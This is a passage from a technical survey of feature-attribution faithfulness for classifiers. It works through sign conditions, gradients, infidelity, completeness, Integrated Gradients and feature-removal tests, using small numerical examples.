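Potyka and colleagues show the limits of these versions with a classifier that has a single feature, C(x) = σ(x²). It could be a simple anomaly detector, where x is the deviation from a normal value and large deviations in either direction are suspicious. Three values are enough:

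| x | x² | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 |

A globally faithful score at x = −0.5 can't be positive, because raising x to 0 lowers the probability from 0.56 to 0.50. It can't be negative either, because raising x to 1 increases the probability to 0.73. Potyka and colleagues conclude that no globally faithful attribution method exists for this classifier. However, the plain version of their definition still permits a score of zero, because it places no condition on zero scores, and only the strong version rules zero out.

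A negative score at −0.5 is still locally faithful. Raising x lowers the probability until x reaches 0 and keeps it below 0.56 until x reaches 0.5. The sign is therefore right for all changes smaller than 1. In general it is right for changes smaller than 2|x|, so the valid distance is 0.2 at x = −0.1 and only 0.02 at x = −0.01. No single ε works for every input. Whatever ε one picks, the sign at x = −ε/4 holds only up to a distance of ε/2. (Potyka and colleagues illustrate this with the input −ε/2 and the point ε, which are 1.5ε apart and so don't quite make the case, but their conclusion is correct.)

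At x = 0, the probability rises whether x increases or decreases. A positive score is therefore wrong about decreases, and a negative score is wrong about increases. A zero score is wrong under the strong version because the feature has an effect. No strongly faithful score exists at this point, even locally.

Such reversals are common. Potyka and colleagues mention body weight and blood pressure, where both high and low values can signal a health risk, and latitude and longitude in models of property demand.

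### Why the gradient passes

Potyka and colleagues' first proposition is that the gradient is locally qualitatively faithful to every differentiable classifier. The partial derivative is the limit of

[C_l(x_−i, x_i + h) − C_l(x)] / h

as h goes to 0. If this limit is positive, the ratio must already be positive for all sufficiently small h. The change in probability then has the same sign as h, so it is positive when the feature rises and negative when it falls. The argument for a negative derivative is the same with the signs reversed. Each feature may need its own distance, but there are finitely many features, so the smallest distance works for all of them.

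The second proposition is that the gradient is globally faithful if the classifier is also monotonic, meaning that, for each feature and class, increasing the feature either never lowers or never raises the class's probability. Suppose the derivative at the input is positive. The probability rises just above the input, and monotonicity prevents it from falling back, so it is higher at every larger value of the feature. By the same reasoning, it is lower at every smaller value. In a logistic regression, each partial derivative has the same sign as the feature's weight at every input, so the gradient is globally faithful.

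The third proposition concerns other methods. If a locally faithful method gives a feature a positive score, the partial derivative is at least zero, and if it gives a negative score, the derivative is at most zero. For a positive score, this follows because the definition makes the ratio above positive for all small h, and a limit of positive numbers can be zero but not negative.

This means a score is unfaithful if its sign is opposite to that of a non-zero derivative, which we can test with a single calculation. Potyka and colleagues go further and say that every faithful method must be "qualitatively equivalent" to the gradient. That doesn't follow, because the proposition allows a method to return zero where the gradient is non-zero, and a non-zero score where the gradient is zero.

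### The trouble with zeros

A method that gives every feature a score of zero is locally and globally faithful to every classifier, because both conditions apply only to non-zero scores. Such a method satisfies both conditions without giving any information about direction.

Potyka and two of the same colleagues later adapted the condition to argumentation graphs, networks of arguments that support or attack one another and whose strengths lie between 0 and 1. In *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024) deliberately leave the meaning of a zero score open, because it "may mean no effect or a changing effect". But they add a separate principle that if the other arguments have changed an argument's strength, at least one of them must have a non-zero score. Scoring everything zero would violate this principle. The gradient also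 violates it under three of the five rules they consider for computing strengths, while Shapley values satisfy it under all five. The gradient satisfies the sign condition under all five rules, whereas Shapley values violate it under all five.

A smaller fix would require a non-zero score wherever the partial derivative is non-zero. The gradient meets this requirement automatically. Together with the third proposition, the requirement implies that every faithful method's score has the same sign as the partial derivative wherever that derivative is non-zero, which is close to the equivalence Potyka and colleagues wanted.

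The gradient can also be zero at a point where the feature has an effect. For example, the probability C(x) = σ(x³) is 0.47 at x = −0.5, 0.50 at 0 and 0.53 at 0.5, and it rises strictly over the whole range. But its derivative, 3x² · σ′(x³), is zero at x = 0. The gradient therefore fails the strong version at this point, although a score of +1 would pass it, even globally. Potyka and colleagues remark that the gradient is globally strongly faithful whenever the classifier is strictly monotonic, but this also requires that the derivative is never zero. They also say that every locally faithful method is strongly faithful if every feature is either strictly monotonic or without effect, but a method that scores every feature zero is a counterexample.

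Potyka and colleagues defend the gradient's score of zero at points where a feature's effect changes direction. They argue that a smooth classifier also has small derivatives near such a point, so zero is approximately right for the surrounding region, whereas averaging gradients over a region could suggest a steady trend that doesn't exist. This is a good defence of zero as a description of the model, but it is less useful to someone who wants to change the output.

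Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, consider someone who can change a feature by a limited amount and wants to raise the output by at least a given amount. They call scores *recourse sensitive* if the scores point in a direction that achieves this whenever one exists. Suppose the output is x², the person can move by at most 1 and the output must rise by at least 0.5. Only a decrease works below x = −0.25, only an increase works above 0.25, and both work in between. At x = 0 the score must therefore be non-zero to be recourse sensitive, but the sign condition allows only zero. Fokkema and colleagues also show that no continuous score can be recourse sensitive for this output. It would have to be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25, so it would be zero somewhere in between, where it should point in one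 of the two directions that work.

The sign condition can also conflict with the idea that a score should reflect what would happen without the feature. In one of Kampik and colleagues' examples, an argument e affects another argument, a, through one supporter and two attackers. As e's initial strength rises from 0 to 1, a weakens until e reaches 0.5, then recovers. At that point, a's strength is about 0.37, and removing e would raise it to 0.5, so a score based on removal would be negative. But strengthening e slightly would also strengthen a, so a negative score fails the sign condition.

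### Kinks, steps and discrete features

The definition doesn't mention derivatives, so it also applies to classifiers that aren't differentiable at some inputs. Only the three propositions require derivatives. Many neural networks use ReLU(x), which returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, so it has a kink at 0. If the slopes on both sides of a kink have the same sign, a score with that sign is locally faithful, but if the slopes have opposite signs, only a score of zero is locally faithful.

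In practice, software computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each step of a program and usually takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, give two examples of how this can go wrong:

- ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is just a complicated way of writing x. Its derivative at 0 is 1, but the software returns 0.
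- ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(−x) has a slope of ½ below 0 and 1 above it. It has no derivative at 0, where the software again returns 0, although the function is strictly increasing.

Both zeros pass the plain sign condition and fail the strong one. Lee and colleagues also construct a program that computes a straight line with slope 1, but for which automatic differentiation returns an arbitrary wrong slope at every number the computer can represent. If that slope is negative, every score has the wrong sign. The program is contrived, and kinks seem a minor worry for ordinary networks. Lee and colleagues prove that if every layer has its own bias parameters (adjustable constants), automatic differentiation gives the correct derivative with respect to the network's parameters wherever that derivative exists. However, attribution needs derivatives with respect to the network's inputs, which the theorem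 does not cover.

Decision trees pose a bigger problem because their output is constant between splits. The same is true of random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many trees. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues point out in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) that the derivative of such a model is zero at most inputs. A small enough change has no effect there, so scoring every feature zero satisfies even the strong local version at every input that isn't exactly on a split, although the user learns nothing from those scores.

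Scholbeck and colleagues recommend replacing the derivative with a *forward difference*, the change in output when a feature increases by a stated amount h:

C_l(x_−i, x_i + h) − C_l(x)

A large enough h will often cross a split. The forward difference also has the right sign for σ(x³) at 0 for any positive h. However, h has to suit the question and the data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on values of x between −5 and 5 and computed differences with h = 1. The differences that started above x = 4 behaved erratically because they relied on predictions outside the training range.

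Any score satisfies the definition when a feature is discrete and ε is small enough. If a pixel takes only whole-number values from 0 to 255, for example, and ε = ½, no other value lies within ε of the present one, so there is nothing to check. Potyka and colleagues avoid this by restricting their definition to continuous features. A natural discrete version would compare the input with the next value up and the next value down, which takes two extra evaluations of the classifier. Unordered categories, such as type of housing, have no "up" or "down". For these, Scholbeck and colleagues measure the change in output when the observed category switches to a chosen reference category, so the sign has meaning only relative to that reference.

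### Whether discrete data explain noisy gradients

The gradient does well on this criterion, yet it has a poor reputation, usually because nearly identical inputs can get very different scores. Potyka and colleagues attribute this instability to discrete data. They argue that researchers have seen the problem mainly with words and pixels, where they create "neighbouring" inputs by masking features, and that even a mathematically continuous network can behave discontinuously under such steps. In that case, the unstable scores would accurately reflect an unstable classifier.

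The second part of this argument is convincing. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), one of the papers Potyka and colleagues cite for the problem, also attributes the unstable scores to the network and doesn't conclude that the attribution methods are broken. But discrete data can't be the whole explanation. *SmoothGrad* (2017) follows the partial derivatives for one pixel along a short straight line between two images that look the same to a person. The derivatives change sharply even though nothing is masked and the line is continuous.

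In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) found noisy gradients in networks whose input is a single real number rather than an image. The networks had random weights and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer, and the gradient was computed at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients in a network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that, for typical pairs of inputs, the correlation between gradients halves with each added layer in networks of this kind. They expect training to reduce the effect, and connections that skip layers also reduce it. Because the networks were untrained, we can't infer from the result how noisy a trained classifier's gradients will be, but it shows that noise can arise even when the feature is continuous.

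*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) likewise traces unstable gradients to the curvature of the network's output. By the first proposition, the gradient's signs are still locally faithful in such a network, but this may be true only over tiny distances.

A common remedy, proposed in *SmoothGrad*, is to average the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), for example, uses about 50 copies with noise of 5% to 20% of the pixel range. But averaging can break the sign condition. In the loan example, the tiny ripple described earlier can turn income's gradient from +0.393 to −0.607, while the averaged gradient stays close to +0.39 because averaging cancels the ripple. By the third proposition, the averaged score is then unfaithful, even though it has the right sign for every change in income of 0.01 or more.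 The negative score, which counts as faithful, has the right sign only for much smaller changes.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) makes a related objection. A gradient's sign applies only at the point where the gradient is computed, and a small perturbation can flip the sign when the gradient is near zero. The method's scores became less stable and did worse on fidelity tests when the feature weighting also used the gradient's sign at each step along the path.

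The definition has this weakness because it requires only that some ε exist, however small. That also makes it hard to test without access to the gradient. If an auditor finds that a sign is wrong for a change of 0.01, the method's defender can reply that it is right for changes below 0.001. Stating a range of changes, such as 0.01 to 0.1 for income, would rule out this reply. One wrong prediction within the range would then refute the score, and the auditor could find it just by querying the classifier.

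## Writing a condition on the size of the scores

The sign condition does not distinguish a score of 0.01 from a score of 100. People who use attribution scores compare their sizes, so they also need a condition on size. The main proposals share the idea that scores should predict how much the output changes when the features change, but they differ in which feature changes they include.

### How well a surrogate predicts

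LIME's scores are the coefficients of a surrogate, so Ribeiro and colleagues judge them by how well the surrogate predicts the classifier's output near the input. This view is still common. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), for example, treats high fidelity as a sign that the explanation is a trustworthy account of the model's local behaviour.

A surrogate can fit a classifier's output closely while attributing it entirely to a feature that the classifier never uses. This can happen in the lending example from Potyka and colleagues, where income stands in for ethnicity. For a numerical version, suppose there are two ethnic groups of equal size. In group A 98% of people have a low income, and in group B 98% have a high income. The classifier ignores income and gives everyone in group A a probability of 0.2 and everyone in group B a probability of 0.8. The best surrogate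 based on income alone predicts 0.212 for low incomes and 0.788 for high ones, and it explains 92% of the variance in the classifier's output.

Picking the surrogate with the best fit would have avoided the mistake here, because one based on ethnicity would fit perfectly. But someone may have left ethnicity off the list of features the surrogate can use, and 92% looks good enough that nobody would look for the missing feature.

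The result also depends on how the program generates its test inputs. If it varies income and ethnicity independently, so that all four combinations are equally common, the best income-only surrogate predicts 0.5 for everyone, is wrong by 0.3 every time, and explains none of the variance. Potyka and colleagues note that the problem gets worse when the test inputs follow the real data, because the correlation in those data hides the mistake. However, independent sampling can produce inputs that never occur, as marginal SHAP does.

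A surrogate's fidelity also depends on the size of the neighbourhood, because a classifier can be nearly straight within a radius of 0.1 and bend sharply within a radius of 1. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) measures fidelity as the root-mean-square error over 50,000 synthetic inputs within a chosen radius. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) add that, as far as they know, LIME implementations do not set aside separate variants for testing, so a surrogate fitted to a few variants may look more accurate than it is.

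A surrogate can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the prediction it is meant to explain. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, require the surrogate to match the classifier's output exactly at the explained input, which they call anchoring. In their experiments, LIME sometimes had a lower average error than their anchored surrogates, which they attribute to LIME not having to meet this requirement.

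Koriche and colleagues also compute a *relevance error*, which measures how far the classifier's outputs differ from the explained output across all inputs to which the surrogate gives the same value as the explained input. LIME did worse on this measure than their own methods, but they designed those methods with it in mind. They prove that for an anchored surrogate with k non-zero coefficients, the relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the average squared error, where a larger σ concentrates the test inputs more tightly around the explained one. With four coefficients, this factor is 16 at σ = 0, where all inputs count equally, and about 1.2 at σ = 3, so the same squared error gives a much tighter bound when the neighbourhood is small.

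### An error that shrinks faster than the change

Potyka and colleagues drop the surrogate and compare the scores directly with the classifier. If the features change by h = (h_1, …, h_k), the scores predict that the output will change by Σ_i h_i · s_i(x). Let e(h) be the error of this prediction:

C_l(x + h) = C_l(x) + Σ_i h_i · s_i(x) + e(h)

It would be pointless to require only that e(h) goes to 0 as h does. The predicted change and the actual change both vanish for tiny h, so any scores would pass, including a million for every feature. Potyka and colleagues therefore require the error to shrink faster than the change itself. An attribution method is *locally quantitatively faithful* if, for every input and class,

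e(h) / ‖h‖ → 0 as h → 0,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h.

The classifier σ(x²), which changes direction at 0, shows how this works. At x = −0.5 its gradient is −0.246, which gives these predictions:

| Change h | Predicted change | Actual change | Error | Error / h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.00246 | −0.00244 | 0.00002 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | −0.0246 | −0.0223 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | −0.369 | +0.169 | 0.538 | 0.36 |

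The last column goes to 0 as h shrinks, so the gradient passes. A score of −0.3 would fail, because the ratio of its error to the size of the change would settle at about 0.054 instead.

Potyka and colleagues' fourth proposition is that the gradient is the only method that passes for a differentiable classifier. To prove it, change feature i alone by an amount t. Dividing the error by t gives

e(h) / t = [C_l(x_−i, x_i + t) − C_l(x)] / t − s_i(x)

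As t goes to 0, the first term on the right becomes the partial derivative ∂C_l/∂x_i, so the whole expression goes to 0 only if s_i(x) equals that derivative. This holds for every feature, so the scores must be the gradient. Conversely, the gradient always satisfies the condition, because a function is differentiable at x precisely when its gradient there makes e(h)/‖h‖ go to 0.

The condition is the textbook definition of the derivative with "score" written in place of "gradient". The proposition is correct, but it is not independent evidence for the gradient, because choosing vanishingly small changes already guarantees the result. Potyka and colleagues acknowledge that one could formalise the size of an influence in other ways. They conclude that the gradient should be the method of choice for differentiable classifiers with continuous features, but this follows only for users who want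 local sensitivity, and those who want contributions need another condition.

The condition is still much stricter than the one on signs. Scoring every feature zero now passes only if the gradient is zero, and the scores must also predict what happens when several features change together. Which scores are faithful again depends on whether the output is expressed as a probability or as log-odds. The log-odds of σ(x²) are x², so the only faithful score at x = −0.5 is −1 for the log-odds and −0.246 for the probability.

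For larger changes, Potyka and colleagues suggest adding second derivatives, which would also give scores to pairs of features. At x = −0.5, the second derivative is about 0.462. For h = 1.5, adding ½ · 0.462 · h² changes the prediction from −0.369 to +0.150, close to the true +0.169. But the explanation would be longer. With 30 features, it would contain 30 scores for single features, 30 for their squares and 435 for pairs.

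### Whether the gradient's error is always smaller

Potyka and colleagues' fifth proposition is that the gradient's error divided by any other method's error goes to 0 as h goes to 0. They take this to show that every other method relies on an inferior approximation of the classifier.

This is true when there is only one feature. With two features it can fail. Take a classifier that near the origin has the form

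C(x_1, x_2) = 0.5 + 0.1 · (x_1 + x_2 + x_2²)

The gradient at (0, 0) is (0.1, 0.1). Let a rival method give the scores (0.2, 0.1), which are plainly wrong about x_1. For a small positive t, the errors are:

| Change in (x_1, x_2) | Gradient's error | Rival's error |
|---|---|---|
| (t, 0) | 0 | −0.1t |
| (0, t) | 0.1t² | 0.1t² |
| (t², t) | 0.1t² | 0 |

When only x_2 changes, both methods make the same prediction and the same error, so the ratio is 1 however small t is. When x_1 also changes by t², only the rival's prediction is exact, because its error about x_1 happens to cancel the curvature in x_2.

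The proof fails at one step. By the fourth proposition, the rival's error divided by ‖h‖ does not go to 0. Potyka and colleagues infer that this ratio stays above some positive number for all small h, but this is guaranteed only in some directions. The claim does hold along any fixed straight line on which the two methods predict different changes. It also holds for the worst error over all changes of a given length, because the rival's worst error is roughly proportional to the length, while the gradient's worst error shrinks faster than the length. So the gradient is the better approximation overall for tiny changes, though not for every one.

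The condition also doesn't test how well a score predicts the effect of a change of any particular size. For σ(x²) at x = −0.5, a score of −0.223 predicts the effect of raising x by 0.1 almost exactly, while the gradient overstates it by about 11%. The score that the condition rates as worse is therefore more useful for planning a change of 0.1.

### Infidelity: stating the changes in advance

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, let the evaluator choose the changes. The evaluator specifies a probability distribution over perturbations I = (I_1, …, I_k), each of which turns the input x into x − I. The *infidelity* of the scores is the average squared error of their predictions:

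E_I [ ( Σ_i I_i · s_i(x) − (C_l(x) − C_l(x − I)) )² ]

A lower value is better, and zero means the scores predict every change in the distribution exactly. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, this treats an attribution as a prediction of the difference in output between two particular inputs. An auditor can check the prediction by querying the classifier, without needing gradients.

Finding the scores with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares problem. It amounts to fitting a linear model without an intercept that predicts changes in output from changes in features. If the perturbations vary in enough directions, the solution is

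s* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ · E[ I · (C_l(x) − C_l(x − I)) ]

With one feature, the best score reduces to the average of I times the drop in output, divided by the average of I². Suppose the only perturbation moves x from −0.5 to 1 in the classifier σ(x²). Then I = −1.5, because the new input is x − I, and the drop in output is 0.562 − 0.731 = −0.169. The best score for this perturbation is therefore −0.169 / −1.5 = +0.113. The gradient at −0.5, which is the best score for very small changes to x, is −0.246. It has the opposite sign and an infidelity of 0.29 for the move to 1.

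Mixing small and large changes gives the large ones more weight in the best score. If half the perturbations raise x by 0.1 and half raise it by 1.5, the larger change counts 225 times as much in the average of I², so it almost completely determines the best score. That score is +0.111, which has the wrong sign for the small change. An evaluator who cares about both should report them separately.

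Yeh and colleagues show that several familiar methods minimise infidelity for particular perturbations:

- For ever smaller changes to one feature at a time, the best scores approach the gradient.
- For setting one feature at a time to zero, they give *occlusion*, which scores each feature by how much the output drops when that feature alone is removed.
- For removing sets of features with a certain weighting of the set sizes, they give Shapley values.

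In the last two cases one must multiply each score by the feature's value, since infidelity uses scores per unit of change.

They also propose perturbations of their own. For images they remove square patches, because the neighbours of a randomly deleted pixel still reveal most of what it showed. On handwritten digits, the resulting infidelity was 2.38 for the gradient (multiplied by the difference from the baseline), 1.88 for Integrated Gradients and 1.20 for SHAP. As expected, the scores computed to minimise this infidelity had the lowest value, 0.46. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input lowered its infidelity to 1.89. This is compatible with the fact that such averaging can break the sign condition, because that condition concerns tiny changes to the input and removing a patch is a large one.

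A small user study suggests why the choice of perturbation matters in practice. Yeh and colleagues trained one model that relied on a picture of a bird or frog and another that relied on the caption beside it. They showed 16 people explanations and asked which half the model used. People were right 88% of the time with scores that minimised infidelity and between 47% and 53% of the time with three gradient-based methods. But the perturbations behind the infidelity-minimising scores removed exactly the picture half or the caption half, so they were built around the question people had to answer. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't choose perturbations this way.

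Two papers can report "infidelity" and measure different things. *FRInGe* (2026) uses 50 random perturbations per image with a standard deviation of 0.02, which comes close to testing local sensitivity. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) replaces square patches and multiplies each set of scores by whatever factor makes it fit best before computing the error, so it tests the proportions of the scores but not their absolute size. If the factor may be negative, a set of scores with every sign reversed would have the same error. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* warns that every choice of perturbations brings its own bias, and presents its results as valid only for its own protocol.

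### Completeness and removing some of the features

Completeness is the special case of infidelity in which the only perturbation moves every feature to its baseline value. Infidelity is then zero exactly when the scores, each multiplied by its feature's change, add up to the change in output. This is one equation in k unknown scores, which is why many different sets of scores satisfy it.

Adding perturbations narrows the choice. For example, the function min(x_1, x_2) outputs 1 at the input (1, 3), and with baseline (0, 0), removing x_1, x_2 or both lowers the output to 0. The scores here are contributions, already multiplied by the change in each feature. The table gives the error in the predicted drop for each removal, and the infidelity if all three removals are equally likely.

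| Scores | Removing x_1 | Removing x_2 | Removing both | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients (1, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Shapley values (½, ½) | −½ | −½ | 0 | 0.17 |
| Occlusion (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Arbitrary scores (−5, 6) | −6 | 5 | 0 | 20.33 |
| Lowest infidelity (⅔, ⅔) | −⅓ | −⅓ | ⅓ | 0.11 |

The scores (−5, 6), which satisfy completeness, have very high infidelity. But no scores correctly predict the change in output for all three removals, and the scores with the lowest infidelity do not satisfy completeness.

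Ancona and colleagues turned this into a series of conditions. An attribution method satisfies *sensitivity-n* if the scores of any n features add up to the drop in output from removing all of them. With N features in total, sensitivity-N is completeness. Occlusion satisfies sensitivity-1 by construction. For the minimum function, sensitivity-1 requires the scores (1, 1), but sensitivity-2 requires scores that add up to 1, so no method can satisfy both.

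Scores cannot satisfy sensitivity-n for every n when features interact. For example, removing x_1 may have an effect only if x_2 is still present, and one number per feature cannot represent that. Ancona and colleagues attribute the problem to nonlinearity, and prove that the methods they study all satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear. Their proof assumes that any nonlinear model has two features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The function x_1² + x_2² is a counterexample to that assumption. It is nonlinear, but with a baseline of zero, occlusion and Integrated Gradients both give the scores (x_1², x_2²), which add up correctly for every set of features. The gradient multiplied by the input gives (2x_1², 2x_2²), which does not add up correctly. Some methods can therefore fail on a nonlinear model without interaction, but all of them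 fail only when features interact.

Since real networks contain interactions, Ancona and colleagues measured how closely each method satisfied the conditions. For each n, they removed 100 random sets of n features and computed the correlation between the summed scores and the drop in output, averaged over 1,000 inputs per dataset. Occlusion did best for small sets and steadily worse as they grew, while Integrated Gradients was better suited to large sets. In a shallow network trained on film reviews, all methods did almost perfectly at nearly every set size, because each word contributed nearly independently of the others. Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying every score by ten would leave the result unchanged. This is one of the problems that infidelity's squared error corrects.

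### Why Integrated Gradients is complete

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a method that is complete even where the output has gone flat. Their function that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat has the formula

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

for x ≥ 0. Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline of 0 to x = 2 and averages the slope on the way. The slope is 1 for the first half of the journey and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in output.

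The general argument is similar. As the input moves in a straight line from the baseline b to x, the output changes at a rate of Σ_i (x_i − b_i) · ∂C_l/∂x_i. Each term belongs to one feature. Integrated Gradients scores a feature by integrating its term along the line, so the scores add up to the total change in the output.

This argument does not require a straight line. For the minimum function, a path from (0, 0) to (1, 3) can raise x_1 first and then x_2. The output stays at 0 until x_2 starts to rise, so the scores are (0, 1). Raising x_2 first gives (1, 0), and averaging the two orders gives the Shapley result, (½, ½). On the straight line, x_1 is always the smaller input, so it gets all the credit.

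Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by symmetry. If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, their scores should be equal. They argue that the straight line is the only single path that always guarantees this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove uniqueness from longer lists of axioms. One list adds three requirements to completeness, and another adds four. Someone who prefers the Shapley values for min(x_1, x_2) can reject one of the added requirements.

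### No approximation is best for every set of changes

Han and colleagues show that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the classifier. The methods differ in which changed inputs they use and in whether they match the classifier's outputs or its slopes. Six of them are:

| Method | Changed inputs | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gaussian noise that shrinks towards zero | Slopes |
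| Averaged gradient | Gaussian noise of a fixed size | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Points between a zero baseline and the input | Slopes |
| LIME | Random sets of features switched off, with more weight near the input | Outputs |
| SHAP | Random sets of features switched off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature switched off at a time | Drops in output |

They then prove what they call a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits the classifier in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least d.

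In the proof, the second neighbourhood is the straight line from the explained input to the input where the explanation's linear model has its largest error. That error is at least d, because d is the smallest worst-case error any linear model can have.

For the function that goes flat, with inputs from 0 to 2, d is ¼ if we measure absolute error. The best straight line, ½x + ¼, is wrong by ¼ at 0, 1 and 2. The gradient at x = 2 gives a flat line at 1, which matches the function from x = 1 to x = 2 but is wrong by 1 at x = 0.

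The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It follows almost directly from the definition of d, and it concerns the worst error, so an explanation could still have a small average error in the second neighbourhood. That neighbourhood may also include inputs nobody cares about. If the classifier is linear, d is 0 and the theorem is trivial. The two best scores for σ(x²), −0.246 and +0.113, illustrate the practical point better, because a user might well want to know about both of the changes they describe.

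Han and colleagues also tested the methods on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from national statistics. For 100 test inputs, they altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed. When they set those features to zero, LIME, SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the plain and averaged gradients did best. Each group did best when the test used the kind of change its methods were built on, so an evaluator can largely determine which methods do best by choosing the test.

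To choose between methods, Han and colleagues propose a check called model recovery, which requires an explanation of a linear classifier to return the classifier's weights. The gradient does this, whereas Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline returns each weight multiplied by the feature's value. They therefore recommend the plain or averaged gradient for continuous features, or a version of Integrated Gradients without the multiplication. But the check favours scores per unit of change by design, much as Potyka and colleagues' condition does, even though contributions, such as those in the investment example, describe a linear model just as exactly.

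## Testing scores by removing features

Infidelity compares the sizes of the scores with changes in the output. A simpler and very common kind of test uses only the order of the scores. The evaluator removes the features the scores rank as most important and checks whether the classifier's output changes.

### From a ranking to a curve

For an input with N features, the procedure has four steps:

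1. Rank the features by score, and call the n highest-scoring ones T_n.
2. Remove T_n from the input, or keep T_n and remove everything else.
3. Record the probability of class l, usually the class that the classifier predicted for the complete input.
4. Repeat this for several values of n and summarise the resulting curve in one number.

Let C_l(x∖T_n) be the probability after removing T_n, and C_l(T_n) the probability when only T_n remains. The common measures differ in what they take a high score to claim:

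- **Comprehensiveness** is C_l(x) − C_l(x∖T_n). It takes the top features to be necessary for the prediction, so higher is better.
- **Sufficiency** is C_l(x) − C_l(T_n). It takes the top features to be enough for the prediction, so lower is better.
- **Area over the perturbation curve** is 1/(K + 1) · Σ_{n=0}^{K} [C_l(x) − C_l(x∖T_n)]. It averages comprehensiveness over the first K removals, so the order within the top K matters too. Higher is better.
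- **Area under the deletion curve** is 1/N · Σ_{n=1}^{N} C_l(x∖T_n). It tests necessity over the whole ranking, and lower is better.
- **Area under the insertion curve** is 1/N · Σ_{n=1}^{N} C_l(T_n). It tests sufficiency over the whole ranking, and higher is better.
- **Prediction gap on important features** is the average of |C_l(x) − C_l(x̃)|, where x̃ is the input with random noise added to T_n. It takes the output to be sensitive to the top features in either direction, so higher is better.
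- **Prediction gap on unimportant features** is the same average with the noise added to all the other features. It takes the output to be insensitive to them, so lower is better.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe comprehensiveness and sufficiency as a formal version of the older tests that erase the most or the least relevant words. Sign conventions vary, and in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher scores are better for both measures.

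For a small example, take a review with the four words "this", "superb", "moving" and "film". The probability of "positive" is 0.5 with no words, "superb" adds 0.3, "moving" adds 0.1 and the other two add nothing. The complete review therefore gets 0.9. Compare the ranking "superb, moving, this, film" with its reverse:

| Measure | Correct ranking | Reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, n = 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
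| Sufficiency, n = 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Area over the perturbation curve, K = 4 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Deletion area | 0.525 | 0.775 |
| Insertion area | 0.875 | 0.625 |

The correct ranking scores best on every measure. But no ranking of these words can get an insertion area above 0.875 or a deletion area below 0.525, because the classifier still gives 0.5 to an empty review. A mediocre value can therefore be the best possible for a given classifier, and values for different classifiers are not comparable.

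The sizes of the scores do not affect the results. Scores of (3, 1, 0, 0) and (0.30, 0.29, 0, 0) for "superb", "moving", "this" and "film" give the same results, although only the first set has its non-zero scores in the right proportion. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) criticise removal tests for this reason in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*.

When features interact, a feature can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary, or the reverse. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "moving", and the classifier outputs 0.9 if either word is present and 0.5 otherwise. "Superb" alone is sufficient, but removing it changes nothing, so a ranking that puts it first has perfect sufficiency and zero comprehensiveness at n = 1. If the classifier instead requires both words to output 0.9, removing "superb" lowers the probability by 0.4, but keeping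 only "superb" also leaves it at 0.5. An evaluator who reports only one of the two measures is therefore choosing whether "important" means necessary or sufficient.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A review without its most important words, or a photograph with thousands of grey pixels, is unlike anything the classifier saw in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that a drop in accuracy is therefore ambiguous. The classifier may have lost information it needs, or it may have made errors because the input was so unlike its training data.

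In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) find this argument too weak. They point out that, for one trained model, replacing the features is clearly what changed the output, and that a model trained on such inputs would be a different model. They object instead that people expect scores to reflect what a model learned from data, while its response to unfamiliar inputs depends partly on chance factors such as its random starting weights.

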